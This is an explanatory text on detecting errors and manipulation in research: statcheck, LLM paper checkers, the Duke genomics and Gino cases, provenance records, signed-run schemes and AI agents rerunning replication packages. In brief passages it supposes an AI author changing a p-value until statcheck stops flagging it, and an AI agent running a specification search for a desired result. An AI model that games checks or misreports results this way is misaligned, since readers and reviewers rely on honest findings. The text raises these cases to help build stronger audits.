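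### Journals that adopted statcheck

Since 2017, the publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on every research article it accepts. It asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, tested this kind of policy by comparing two journals that had introduced statcheck into peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. They examined more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Both inconsistencies overall and those that changed whether a result was statistically significant fell considerably faster at the journals with statcheck.

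Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support. The journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, so other reforms at the same journals could have contributed. Nuijten and Wicherts also used statcheck to measure errors, so their study shows a decrease only in the kind statcheck detects. Other kinds remain, such as the coding errors that Institute for Replication teams found in recent *Psychological Science* articles.

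### Language models that look for errors

Language models can look for a much wider range of mistakes than statcheck and GRIM, including faulty proofs and claims that contradict a table. In an early test, models checked 13 computer science papers, each with one planted error, and found 7 of the errors, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

Measuring how often such a checker raises false alarms takes a lot of work, because an expert has to examine each alarm. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) instead uses other language models to judge whether a checker has found the error that a paper's authors described. This gives a reasonable count of known errors found, but only a rough estimate of precision, the share of flags that are correct.

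In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used human judges. Their checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, looks only for objective mistakes, not matters of opinion such as novelty or writing quality. One model lists possible mistakes, and a second tries to remove the false alarms. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

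The researchers then examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate how many errors the checker misses, they planted 90 in copies of papers they had co-authored. The checker found 60% of the planted errors.

| Kind of mistake | Share of all flags | Planted mistakes found |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% |
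| Table or figure | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-reference | 5.3% | 53.8% |

Most of the mistakes were minor. In one more serious case, a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. No test of the paper's internal consistency would have caught this error. The checker could not search the web, so the correct size must have come from its training.

The 83.2% precision is uncertain partly because the judges were the study's own authors and knew that the checker had flagged every item. They also drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision may differ for ordinary papers. Seriousness was harder to judge. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as potentially serious and the humans rated 86, but only 62 received that rating from both.

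The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Bianchi and colleagues still found an increase when they checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices cannot fully explain the rise. But 60 papers are too few to show whether the checker was equally precise for every year, so part of it could be false alarms.

These rates apply only to one combination of model and instructions, so someone has to measure them again if a company replaces the model. Journals that adopt AI checkers, as the AEA has begun to do with Refine, need such rates to know how much to trust a flag.

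### Narrow rules for a machine auditor

An AI system that audits research could borrow statcheck's basic design, a narrow and exact rule with a measured error rate. Anyone can repeat the calculation behind a statcheck flag, whereas confirming a flaw in a proof takes an expert. Many of statcheck's false alarms also have known causes, such as corrected p-values. This design does not guarantee better precision. Schmidt's figure for statcheck's precision, 60.4%, is lower than the GPT-5 checker's 83.2%, although the two look for different errors.

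Language models and rule-based checks also work well together. Böschen suggests that language models could help extract results reported in unusual ways. A model could also search the methods section for a correction that would explain a mismatch. A fixed rule would then do the arithmetic, so the model would not have to decide whether the numbers agree. The auditor should separate the results it could not read from those that passed, since a statcheck report with no errors may cover only 60% of a paper's tests.

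Consistency among reported statistics is weaker evidence when an AI system wrote the paper. The system could run statcheck on its own draft and change a p-value until the flag disappeared, without returning to the data. An auditor would also need to check the reported numbers against the code's output.

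## Manipulated results: the Duke genomics and Gino cases

Changing a p-value until statcheck stops flagging it would be manipulation, and a human author can do that as easily as an AI system. The checks described so far are mostly for finding honest mistakes, which authors will usually fix once someone points them out. An author who manipulates a result knows that the evidence does not support it, and may prepare the files to pass these checks. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error. But manipulation and honest error can produce the same wrong number, so finding the number rarely shows which caused it.

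### Four ways to manipulate a result

Authors can alter the data before the analysis begins. In the earlier survey of 500 people, the training program had an estimated effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.12, which was not significant. If 250 people took the training and someone adds 2 points to the outcomes of six of them, the group's average rises by 12/250, or about 0.05. The standard error hardly changes, so the t-statistic rises from 1.67 to about 2.07. The effect now appears significant, even if every later step of the analysis is correct.

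Specification search means trying many analyses of unaltered data and reporting one that gives the desired result. If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, and twenty independent analyses have a 64% chance of giving at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Researchers can then deposit a short, clean script for the analysis they reported. An AI agent prompted to find a desired result could run the whole search in minutes.

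Someone can also manipulate a result by changing labels. Suppose 5 of 10 treated patients and 5 of 10 untreated patients recover. Swapping the labels of two treated patients who did not recover and two untreated patients who did changes the counts to 7 of 10 and 3 of 10. Random label errors usually pull an effect toward zero, so errors that all favor the hypothesis are more suspicious. They do not prove manipulation, because authors may also check less carefully when they like the result.

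Finally, authors can report a number that no program produced. A rerun should catch this, but only if the package includes code for that number and the evaluator compares the output with the paper. Even then, a friendly evaluator may mistake the mismatch for a typo and let the authors correct it. When the data aren't available for a rerun, GRIM can sometimes expose an invented average.

| Manipulation | Result of a rerun | Further evidence needed |
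|---|---|---|
| Altered input data | Matches the paper | Raw data from a source the authors do not control, and the history of the files |
| Undisclosed specification search | Matches the paper | A list of the analyses tried, or a plan registered before the authors saw the data |
| Labels changed in the favorable direction | Matches the paper | The original record of who or what belonged to each group |
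| Printed numbers that no code produced | Differs from the paper, or gives nothing to compare | The complete code, the raw data and logs of the original run |

### The Duke chemotherapy predictors

In November 2006 a group at Duke University that included Anil Potti and his mentor Joseph Nevins claimed in *Nature Medicine* that it could predict which cancer patients would respond to which drugs. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, describe the method in three steps:

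1. From a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines grown in laboratories, choose those most sensitive and those most resistant to a drug.
2. Use microarray data to find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Fit a model to these genes and apply it to a patient's tumor to predict whether the drug will work.

The idea was attractive because the panel's sensitivity data for every chemotherapy drug in use were public. A later paper suggested such predictions might have raised the response rate in one group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the original. Duke had also begun clinical trials based on the work, as Coombes recounts in *Cell Lines, Chemotherapy Response, and the Need for Reproducible Research*.

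### Working backward from the published numbers

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, first examined the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. The Duke group had posted its model-fitting software and some data, but no complete script showing which cell lines, samples and labels had gone into each result. Baggerly and Coombes had to infer these from the numbers and figures.

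For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke group had posted a table of 8,958 rows and 144 columns without gene or sample names. Baggerly and Coombes worked out by experimenting how the group had rescaled the numbers. They rescaled the public cell-line data the same way and compared every row of one table with every row of the other. Every row had a perfect match, which identified the 22 cell lines used for training. The "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed. One line labeled "sensitive" had a name that stood for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

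The test data had similar problems. The Duke paper reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients, but the study it cited as its source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and some duplicates were labeled sensitive in one place and resistant in another. The Duke group later replaced the table with a list of 95 samples. That list had 15 duplicates, 6 of them with contradictory labels.

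For another drug, cisplatin, the group had published a list of 45 genes that did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines at all. When Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the source table, the new list separated them clearly. They then searched for the cell lines that would make the Duke software return as many genes from the new list as possible, and reproduced the published figure exactly.

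The software returned 41 of the 45 shifted entries. The other four were for the DNA repair genes ERCC1, ERCC4 and FANCM, which the Duke paper had highlighted as a sign that its predictor made biological sense. Two of the four were not on the microarray that supplied the data. An evaluator with the full script could have rerun it, compared only the figure and found a perfect match. Comparing the gene list as well would have exposed the shift and the four extra entries.

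The gene list for pemetrexed had the same one-row shift, and its labels were also reversed. The reversal mattered because researchers in a trial were choosing between pemetrexed and cisplatin for patients with lung cancer. If the method worked, reversed labels could lead them to choose the wrong drug.

For paclitaxel and doxorubicin, figures in two of the group's papers also had opposite labels, yet both papers reported predictions that were better than chance. Reversing the labels should turn good predictions into bad ones, although the group may not have used the labels in the figures for its predictions. When Baggerly and Coombes followed the method without the errors, their predictions were no better than chance.

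They described simple mistakes that poor documentation had hidden, and did not allege fraud. They wrote that such mistakes could lead "well-meaning investigators" to argue in good faith for ineffective drugs. Their reconstruction showed that the results were wrong, but it could not show whether the errors were deliberate.

### Three years to stop the trials

Baggerly and Coombes told the Duke group about their doubts before publishing a critical letter with a colleague in 2007. Potti and Nevins replied that their approach was "reproducible and robust". When Baggerly and Coombes submitted their full analysis in September 2009, trials were still using the predictions to assign treatment. Duke suspended the trials that October, restarted them in early 2010 after an outside review, and stopped them for good later that year, about three years after the letter.

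Potti resigned in 2010. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, announced its decision in November 2015, nine years after the original paper. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) states that Potti "engaged in research misconduct". By then the case had led to more than ten retractions and several settled lawsuits, according to Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015).

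Bloomberg Law's *Patients, Researchers Demand Further Prosecution in Duke Case* (2015) reports that ORI's finding covered altered data sets and falsified grant applications. Potti neither admitted nor denied guilt, and accepted five years of restrictions on research funded by the US Public Health Service. Some patients and researchers thought this was too lenient and objected that ORI had looked only at Potti. The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) criticized the settlement for not addressing how much the university's deans had known.

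Even with ORI's finding, some of the errors in the papers may have been accidental. Shifting a gene list by one row is an easy mistake to make, and it doesn't make a predictor look more accurate. Baggerly and Coombes had seen similar mistakes elsewhere, including one in which someone mislabeled about a third of a dataset by deleting a single Excel cell. It took an official investigation to establish that data had also been altered to improve a result.

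### Spreadsheet evidence in the Gino case

Francesca Gino was a professor at Harvard Business School who studied why people lie and cheat. In July 2021, the three researchers who write the blog Data Colada told the school they believed she had manipulated data in several studies. In June 2023, Data Colada published a four-part series alleging fraud in four papers she had co-authored.

Some of the evidence came from calcChain, a hidden list in Excel files that records the order in which Excel calculates formulas. Office Watch explains that Excel keeps this list even when Track Changes is off. If someone moves a row, its formulas can keep their old place in the list. From such traces, the bloggers inferred that someone had moved participants from one experimental group to another. Rerunning the analysis would not reveal this because it uses only the spreadsheet's current values.

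For a 2020 paper, the bloggers relied on odd patterns in the data. In one study, 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day. They then read about a networking event and rated on seven scales how dirty, ashamed or otherwise impure it made them feel. The paper reported the highest ratings in the duties group. But in the public data, suspiciously few people in this group had answered all 1s, and suspiciously many had answered all 2s or all 3s. The bloggers suspected that someone had changed 1s to 2s and 3s.

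Harvard's investigators could test this because they had an earlier version of the data from Gino's account with the survey company Qualtrics. Gino had told them where to find it. A forensic firm matched the two versions using participants' written answers, because the earlier version had no ID numbers. Simmons (2024) describes the outcome in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*.

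The impurity ratings differed between the original and altered files in 104 rows, 88 of them in the duties group. In that group, 58 people's ratings went from all 1s to all 2s, 18 people's went from all 1s to all 3s, and another 12 people had even higher values in the altered file. In the hopes group, where the hypothesis predicted low ratings, one person's average fell from 4.1 to 2.0. The published effect appeared only in the altered file.

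Simmons is one of the three bloggers, and Gino was suing him when he wrote this. But the comparison comes from Harvard's report, and Simmons published the data and code for his own analysis. The comparison is strong evidence that someone changed the ratings, but it does not by itself show who did.

### Harvard's findings and Gino's denial

Harvard's internal investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct. In 2023 the business school's dean placed her on leave for two years, took away her named professorship and required her to request retractions. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, the first time it had done so to any professor since formalizing its modern tenure rules about eighty years earlier, according to *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard 'Tries To Completely Sidestep' The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026). These are her employer's findings and sanctions, and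 no court has ruled on whether she manipulated data.

Gino denies the allegations. Her lawyers argue that Harvard relied on its own committee's conclusions, stopped her from hiring a data expert by limiting her to two advisers, and in effect made her prove her innocence. They also cite testimony that she had dropped studies when the data did not support her ideas. Gino says Harvard's finding on the 2020 paper depended on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own forensic expert disagreed with.

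In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers for $25 million. The court dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024 but let a breach-of-contract claim continue. Harvard countersued in August 2025, alleging that she had used a falsified dataset to defend herself, which she also denies.

*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026), another post by one of the bloggers, summarizes the report of Harvard's expert on that dataset. Harvard had copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024. The disputed file was only in the later copy, and the earlier one had a different file with the same name in the same folder. Excel's record showed that someone had last saved the disputed file in September 2023, but the operating system dated it to July 2010. Copying a file can make the system's date later than Excel's, but not earlier, so the expert concluded that someone had backdated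 it. A system log also showed that the file came from a USB drive. This evidence comes from Harvard's side, and the claim is still undecided.

On 2 November 2026, Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the judge found a "substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" for Harvard's decision but did not determine whether Gino had committed misconduct.

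Gino has asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim. As of 30 November, the court had not issued a final judgment (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard's counterclaim was still pending, as was its request for sanctions over evidence it says Gino destroyed.

### Data-sharing rules and specification search

Brodeur, Cook and Neisser (2024), in *p-Hacking, Data type and Data-Sharing Policy*, found that rules requiring authors to publish their data and code made them share more data but did not reduce p-hacking, which includes specification search and selective reporting of significant results. Such rules might have discouraged specification search by making authors fear that someone would notice it. The study used 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 articles published in leading economics journals between 2002 and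 2020.

The main method in a working-paper version (Brodeur, Cook and Neisser, 2022) is the caliper test, which counts the results just above and just below the significance threshold of 1.96, for example between 1.76 and 2.16. Without p-hacking or publication bias, the two counts should be about equal. The excess above the threshold was no smaller in articles with complete data and code on the journal's website than in other articles, and introducing a sharing rule made no clear difference.

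The estimates rule out a drop of more than 7.8 percentage points in the share of these near-threshold results that were significant, but a smaller drop could still be useful. If 55% of them were significant when 50% should have been, a drop of 5 points would remove the entire excess.

Another comparison in the study makes a large deterrent effect less likely. Outsiders can rarely get administrative data such as tax records, so authors who use such data have less reason to fear a check. Yet results from administrative data showed no more p-hacking than results from data that authors collected themselves.

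Compliance was also incomplete. Three to five years after a journal introduced its rule, about 60% of articles had full data and code, and about 20% had neither. Even a complete package normally contains only the analyses the authors kept. A reader has to guess what else they tried, and few readers make the effort. The AEA's reruns began only in 2019, so the study provides little evidence on whether a data editor deters specification search.

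### Cooperative review and investigation

Artifact evaluators assume that authors want their work to run, so they use the authors' files, follow their instructions and let them make repairs. Investigators of suspected manipulation need records that the person under suspicion did not control, or copies made before that person could change them. In the Duke case, these included public data on cell lines and patients. In the Gino case, they included a survey company's file and an early copy of a laptop.

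Corrections can remove evidence, even when authors make them in good faith. After its second correction, the Duke group took the original doxorubicin table off its website. The full analysis was possible partly because Baggerly and Coombes had already obtained the table. They put their own files on a public page, *Reproducibility of Chemopredictors from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009), and froze most of it so that readers could see it had not changed. Investigations also take far longer than artifact evaluation. EuroSys evaluators had about 20 days in 2025, whereas Harvard investigated for nearly two years before imposing sanctions, and ORI issued its finding more than five years after scrutiny of Potti's work began.

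Turning every artifact review into a fraud investigation would be a mistake. Most faults that reviewers find are ordinary and quick for willing authors to fix, and fewer authors would volunteer if reviewers treated them as suspects. Reviewers are also often students, who lack the training and legal protection to accuse anyone of fraud.

If manipulated papers are rare, false alarms could make up a large share of the flags from even a fairly accurate check, as they did with statcheck. A false accusation of fraud also does far more harm than a false report of a typing error.

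Cooperative review can still make manipulation harder. Conferences and journals can keep authors' original submissions, ask everyone for raw data and a list of the analyses they tried, and report serious suspicions to an editor or the authors' institution. Records that authors cannot alter would also help. Routine requests do not imply an accusation, and they can have a large effect, as Miyakawa's requests for raw data did.

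## Containers, workflow systems and provenance records

Baggerly and Coombes had to reconstruct the Duke analyses from the published results. Software can make such reconstruction unnecessary by recording an analysis while it runs, which produces a provenance record of the inputs, code and steps behind an output. Other tools preserve the software used so that someone can run the analysis again.

### What has to stay the same

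To get the same numbers from an analysis, a researcher may have to hold seven things fixed.

| What to fix | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data version | An agency revises a public dataset after the authors download it. |
| Code version | A link leads to the latest code instead of the code behind the paper. |
| Software environment | A newer version of a package has a different default setting. |
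| Parameters | The authors typed a cutoff value by hand and did not save it. |
| Random seed | A new seed puts different patients in the training group. |
| Order of steps | Someone removes outliers after calculating the averages instead of before. |
| Hardware | Parallel processors add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. |

Hardware is the hardest of the seven to preserve. Keahey and colleagues note that some artifacts depend on special features of machines that later become unavailable. The other six are digital, so authors can save them, but most tools cover only some of the six.

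### Containers and their recipes

Containers preserve the software environment. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes between sharing an image and sharing a Dockerfile. An image is a snapshot of all the files in the environment, including programs and libraries. A Dockerfile is a recipe for building an image with Docker, a popular container tool. A typical recipe starts from a standard Python image, installs a list of packages and copies in the authors' code.

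A Docker image fixes the exact version of every package, but the Dockerfile used to build it may not. If the Dockerfile names a package without a version number, Docker installs whichever version is current when the image is rebuilt. The standard Python image that the build starts from may also have changed since the original build.

Malka and colleagues collected 5,298 builds from GitHub that had succeeded between July and October 2023. When they ran the same recipes less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still produced an image. Only 43 of the failures came from a missing starting image. For 1,096 of the successful rebuilds, they could compare the installed packages with those in the original image.

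| How closely all the packages matched | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same packages, in any version | 573 | 52% |
| Same first part of the version number (2 in 2.3.1) | 406 | 37% |
| Same first two parts (2.3 in 2.3.1) | 271 | 25% |
| Exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |

These figures do not measure how often a scientific result would change, since a new version of a package the analysis never uses makes no difference. The sample also consists of general software projects, whose developers may leave version numbers open on purpose to get security fixes. A researcher who wants exact reruns has good reason to specify every version.

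Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested a broader sample of 2,000 GitHub repositories and could build an image from only 56%. This is lower than the 72% for Malka's group, probably because that group started with recipes that had already worked. Only 2.7% of Solarin's images were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt, and better build settings raised that by 18.6 percentage points. Few researchers need an exact match, since a different timestamp or a leftover log file is enough to break it.

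Authors can avoid rebuilding an image by keeping it, but images often disappear. Malka and colleagues identified where developers had stored 3,620 of the original images, and 2,079 (57%) were no longer accessible. A long-term archive such as Zenodo is safer than the registries where developers routinely delete old images. It also makes sense to deposit the recipe, because an image is hard to inspect or modify. With the recipe, a reader can see what the authors installed and try the analysis with different software versions.

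A container uses the host computer's operating system kernel instead of including its own, and a container image usually works on only one type of processor.

### Artifacts at five systems conferences

Many systems researchers do not take even simple steps to preserve their artifacts. *Longevity of Artifacts in Leading Parallel and Distributed Systems Conferences* (Guilloteau, Ciorba and colleagues, 2024) examined how artifacts were shared in 296 papers from five 2023 conferences, including EuroSys. The study did not rerun the artifacts.

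Of 168 links to artifacts, 154 still worked. But when authors shared only a Git repository, 93% did not say which commit they had used. About 20% of the artifacts used containers, and Guilloteau and colleagues thought only 56% of those might be reusable.

They propose a longevity badge, with up to four points each for availability, software environment and experimental platform. An artifact would need to average at least three points to earn it. Only 2 of the 168 papers might qualify, although 101 had already earned the highest existing badge.

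The standard that only 2 of 168 artifacts met is demanding, and failing it does not mean that the other 166 will soon stop working. Guilloteau and colleagues want authors to use shared public machines and package managers such as Nix and Guix, which few researchers know. Not every artifact needs to last. Keahey and colleagues note that results tied closely to current technology may matter now but have limited value later.

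### Workflow systems

A workflow system runs the steps of an analysis in the right order. In Snakemake, researchers write rules that each name an output file, the input files it needs and the command that produces it. According to teaching material from the University of Virginia, Snakemake works out the order of the steps from these rules.

The earlier survey analysis would need one rule to stack the two exports of birth records, one to merge them with the survey, and one to run the regression. If a researcher requests the regression table, Snakemake traces its dependencies back to the merged file and then to the stacked birth records, and runs the three steps in order. Nobody has to remember the sequence or copy commands from a README.

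The workflow systems Snakemake and Nextflow build on the programming languages Python and Groovy, respectively. According to *Evaluation of tools for describing, reproducing and reusing scientific workflows* (2022), both automatically set up the software environment that the workflow's author specifies. Galaxy has more than 7,500 built-in tools and a web interface for biologists who do not program.

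Workflow systems are popular in biology. nf-core, a community that develops Nextflow workflows, reports that Nextflow has become the most widely adopted of them, based on citations between 2018 and 2024. Guilloteau and colleagues found no workflow systems in the artifacts from the five computer systems conferences. Those artifacts relied on long scripts or on commands for evaluators to copy.

Published workflows often stop working. In *Why workflows break*, Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues (2012) studied workflows for Taverna, an older system, and found that as many as 80% either failed to run or gave different results. This was mainly because the workflows depended on outside resources, such as web services, that had changed or disappeared. If a step calls a service that no longer exists, the workflow can't be rerun from a record of the order of its steps.

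*How do users design scientific workflows?* (2023) took 1,602 repositories from a public catalog of Snakemake workflows and tried to have Snakemake draw a diagram of each workflow's steps. This worked for only 362 (23%), even though drawing the diagram does not require running the analysis. The test was automatic and assumed that Snakemake would find the main file from the top folder, so a person might have got many of the others to work. But some of the 362 may still fail when run.

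### Tracing what a run touches

Containers and workflow systems depend on authors to list what their code needs, and authors often forget something. Many seem to have done so with the biomedical notebooks that Samuel and Mietchen tested. Tracing tools make the list automatically.

In *ReproZip*, Chirigati, Shasha and Freire describe a tool that monitors the requests a program sends to the operating system. A program has to make such a request whenever it opens a data file or loads a library, so ReproZip can record everything the run used. It then packs these files and the settings into a single file. *Using ReproZip for Reproducibility and Library Services* explains that this works for software in any language, and that a companion program unpacks the file on another computer.

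A trace covers only what happened in that run. If a script draws a figure only when the user selects an option, and the author did not select it, the package may lack the files for the figure. ReproZip also cannot pack a web service that runs on someone else's computer.

### The record behind one table cell

Provenance records from different tools are easier to compare if they use the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes its three basic parts:

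- An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a script or a number in a table.
- An activity is something that happens over time, such as running a script. It uses entities and generates new ones.
- An agent is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity.

In the survey example, the published table has a t-statistic of 2.36. That cell is an entity, and a provenance record could trace it back through three activities, each with the analyst as its agent.

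| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|
| Stack the exports | Spring export (500 rows), autumn export (500 rows) | Birth records (1,000 rows) |
| Merge by identifier | Survey (500 rows), birth records (1,000 rows) | Merged file (1,000 rows) |
| Run the regression | Merged file (1,000 rows) | Table cell (t = 2.36) |

The provenance record shows that the survey had 500 rows going into the merge and the merged file has 1,000, a sign of trouble that isn't visible in the published cell. A reader can notice this without understanding the code, or a program could flag it.

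However, PROV does not require row counts, so either the tool that makes the record has to add them or the authors have to keep the merged file so that a reader can count the rows. The record also cannot show whether the jump in rows is a mistake. The extra rows would be correct if researchers had interviewed each person twice and wanted one row per interview.

### Plans, runs and levels of detail

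*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the plan for an analysis from the record of what happened when it ran. In a survey analysis, for example, the plan would include the merge but not the number of rows the merge produced. The paper's format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, can hold both. It is a folder containing the files and a human- and machine-readable description of how they are related.

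The format has three levels of detail. Process Run Crate describes one or more programs, even if someone ran them by hand without a workflow system. If a person uses one program to copy the first ten lines of a file and another to sort them, the record connects the two steps because the output of the first is the input of the second. Workflow Run Crate describes a whole workflow with its inputs and outputs, and Provenance Run Crate adds each step and the intermediate files.

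In the survey example, a record at the middle level would list the survey, the two exports and the final table, but not the merge. Galaxy exports records at this level, although it adds its own files about the run. StreamFlow, another of the six workflow systems that have adopted the format, exports records at the most detailed level.

Offering simpler levels makes the format easier to adopt. An earlier format, CWLProv, required details of every step, and only one program supported it. Leo and colleagues suspect that one of the main reasons for this limited support was that CWLProv was hard to implement. They also built a tool that can rerun some workflows from their records, but they concede that this will not always be possible.

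Records can also become separated from the files they describe. *TRACEs* (2026) addresses this by embedding a record in every output file.

### Records that authors control

Authors who write the record can also change it. The survey's analyst could open the file and replace 1,000 rows with 500. A record can also be accurate but incomplete, as when someone tries twenty regressions and keeps the record of only one. Keita and Homan make this objection to popular logging tools such as Weights & Biases, because authors decide what to log and which runs to share.

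A digest, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, helps reveal changes to the file, because altering even one character gives a different digest. But an author who alters a file can also calculate a new digest. A digital signature makes changes to the record detectable if someone else holds the secret key needed to sign it, because the signature will no longer match if the author alters the record.

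### Certification by the computing site

The TRACE project, short for "Transparency Certified" and unrelated to TRACEs, gives this job to the operators of the computers on which researchers work. Li, McPhillips and colleagues (2025), in *TROV*, describe how it works:

1. Before an analysis starts, the computing system lists the files available to it, with a digest of each.
2. The system runs the code and may enforce conditions, such as blocking internet access.
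3. It lists the files again. If nothing else could change them during the run, any new or altered files must have come from the analysis.
4. It signs the record, and an independent service signs that signature to confirm the date.

The system must justify each claim in the record. If it claims that the record includes all the input data, for example, part of the justification could be that the code had no internet access. This requires a certificate stating that the system can block internet access.

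A signed record of the run would be especially useful for confidential data. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that 62% of the 384 papers the AEA's lab assessed in 2025 used data with access restrictions. The lab got private access for 45% of those papers, so it did not have the data for about a third of all the papers. If a data center that holds tax records, for example, signed a record of the run, a journal could confirm that the code and tables matched the record without seeing the data. A signed record would also help when a study used a commercial language model that the company has since withdrawn.

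Anyone can try the approach with SIVACOR, a TRACE system that a journal or university can run. Authors run their package on it before submission and receive a signed record. Vilhuber estimates that 20% to 40% of AEA submissions would be suitable. Partners at central banks and the World Bank are building their own versions.

Vilhuber describes the extra computing as easy, so most of the effort would probably be administrative. Each site has to document its procedures and protect its signing key. The first journal to receive a record from a site checks whether the site's process is good enough, and other journals can then rely on that judgment. This saves work, but the other journals may repeat any mistake the first one makes.

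A signature confirms only that the site followed its process, so a TRACE system would certify the analysis despite its duplicated rows. If one script did all three steps without saving the merged file, the jump in rows would not appear in the record. Li and colleagues expect most records to divide an analysis into several supervised steps, which would help reveal the jump.

Authors could also try many analyses on their own computers and certify only the last. This is harder with confidential data that researchers can use only at one site, because the site could log every attempt. As of June 2026, the standard still lacked a way to describe the software environment, which was planned for the next release.

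### Nonrepudiable results

Keita and Homan propose a scheme that works on the author's own computer. They want conferences to require "nonrepudiable" results, a term from computer security for actions that a person cannot later deny. A signed record must tie the reported numbers to a particular run, and anyone must be able to verify it. The recording software must not change the computation or read the data, and the author must not hold the signing key.

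Their tool, K-Veritas, requires authors to type a short command in front of the one they normally use. It saves what the program prints, takes digests of the source code before and after the run, and measures how hard the computer is working. When the run ends, it combines these into a record R and sends only the record's digest to a server. The server returns a signature, Sign(Hash(R)), without seeing the data or results.

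Keita and Homan show that altering R afterward would require breaking the signature method or the digest, both of which are practically impossible, but R may have been inaccurate from the start. They acknowledge that someone who tampers with the operating system could give the tool false measurements. The server also cannot check whether a digest describes a real run, so the scheme depends on nobody having modified the recording software. TRACE is stronger here because the author does not control the computer.

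K-Veritas does more than TRACE to address selective reporting. It registers every run with the server, including failures, and the final report states how many there were. An author who ran twenty regressions separately and reported one would have to explain the other nineteen. But a script that tried all twenty at once would count as one run, and the server has no record of runs made without the tool.

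Like TRACE, the scheme does not evaluate the research itself. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes an AI research system, also separates scientific validity from whether the files, the run and the result pass checks.

Keita and Homan compare the work for authors to adding a logging library. Conferences would face larger costs for servers, storage, audits and security. One organization could also gain too much influence over which results count as legitimate, so Keita and Homan suggest several independent signing services. They propose making signed records optional at first, then expected, and finally required, which they think would take three to eight years.

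The public registry held 43 records when the proposal was revised in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether the scheme deters anyone. Short runs are also hard to verify. One of the records covers a run of 1.8 seconds, and according to the report, there was too little hardware data to judge whether the measurements came from a single real computation. Many analyses in economics and psychology are just as quick. A regression on 1,000 survey rows takes a fraction of a second, so hardware measurements could hardly distinguish it from a script that prints the desired answer.

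## AI agents that rerun human replication packages

Few papers come with a signed record of the run behind their results, so most checks still require someone to run the code again. Much of this work can now be done by AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to try next. In 2024, ChatGPT failed at most such checks when people left the work to it. By 2026, the best agents could rerun most working packages by themselves. There is much less evidence on whether they can find errors in the code.

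### The 2024 trial

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (*PNAS*, June 2026) reports a randomized trial held in 2024. The organizers assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, the code or the data themselves.

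Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. The organizers had already reproduced the chosen results with only small changes, such as new file paths. At each event, two of the papers had errors that the organizers knew about but had not made public.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
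|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

Major errors are those that could affect a paper's claims, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many of these as human-only teams did. There is little evidence that this was because they relied too much on ChatGPT. Among AI-assisted teams, those that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors, although the difference was not statistically significant. A few very successful human-only teams may account for much of the gap, because the standard deviation among these teams was 2.57, well above their average of 1.70.

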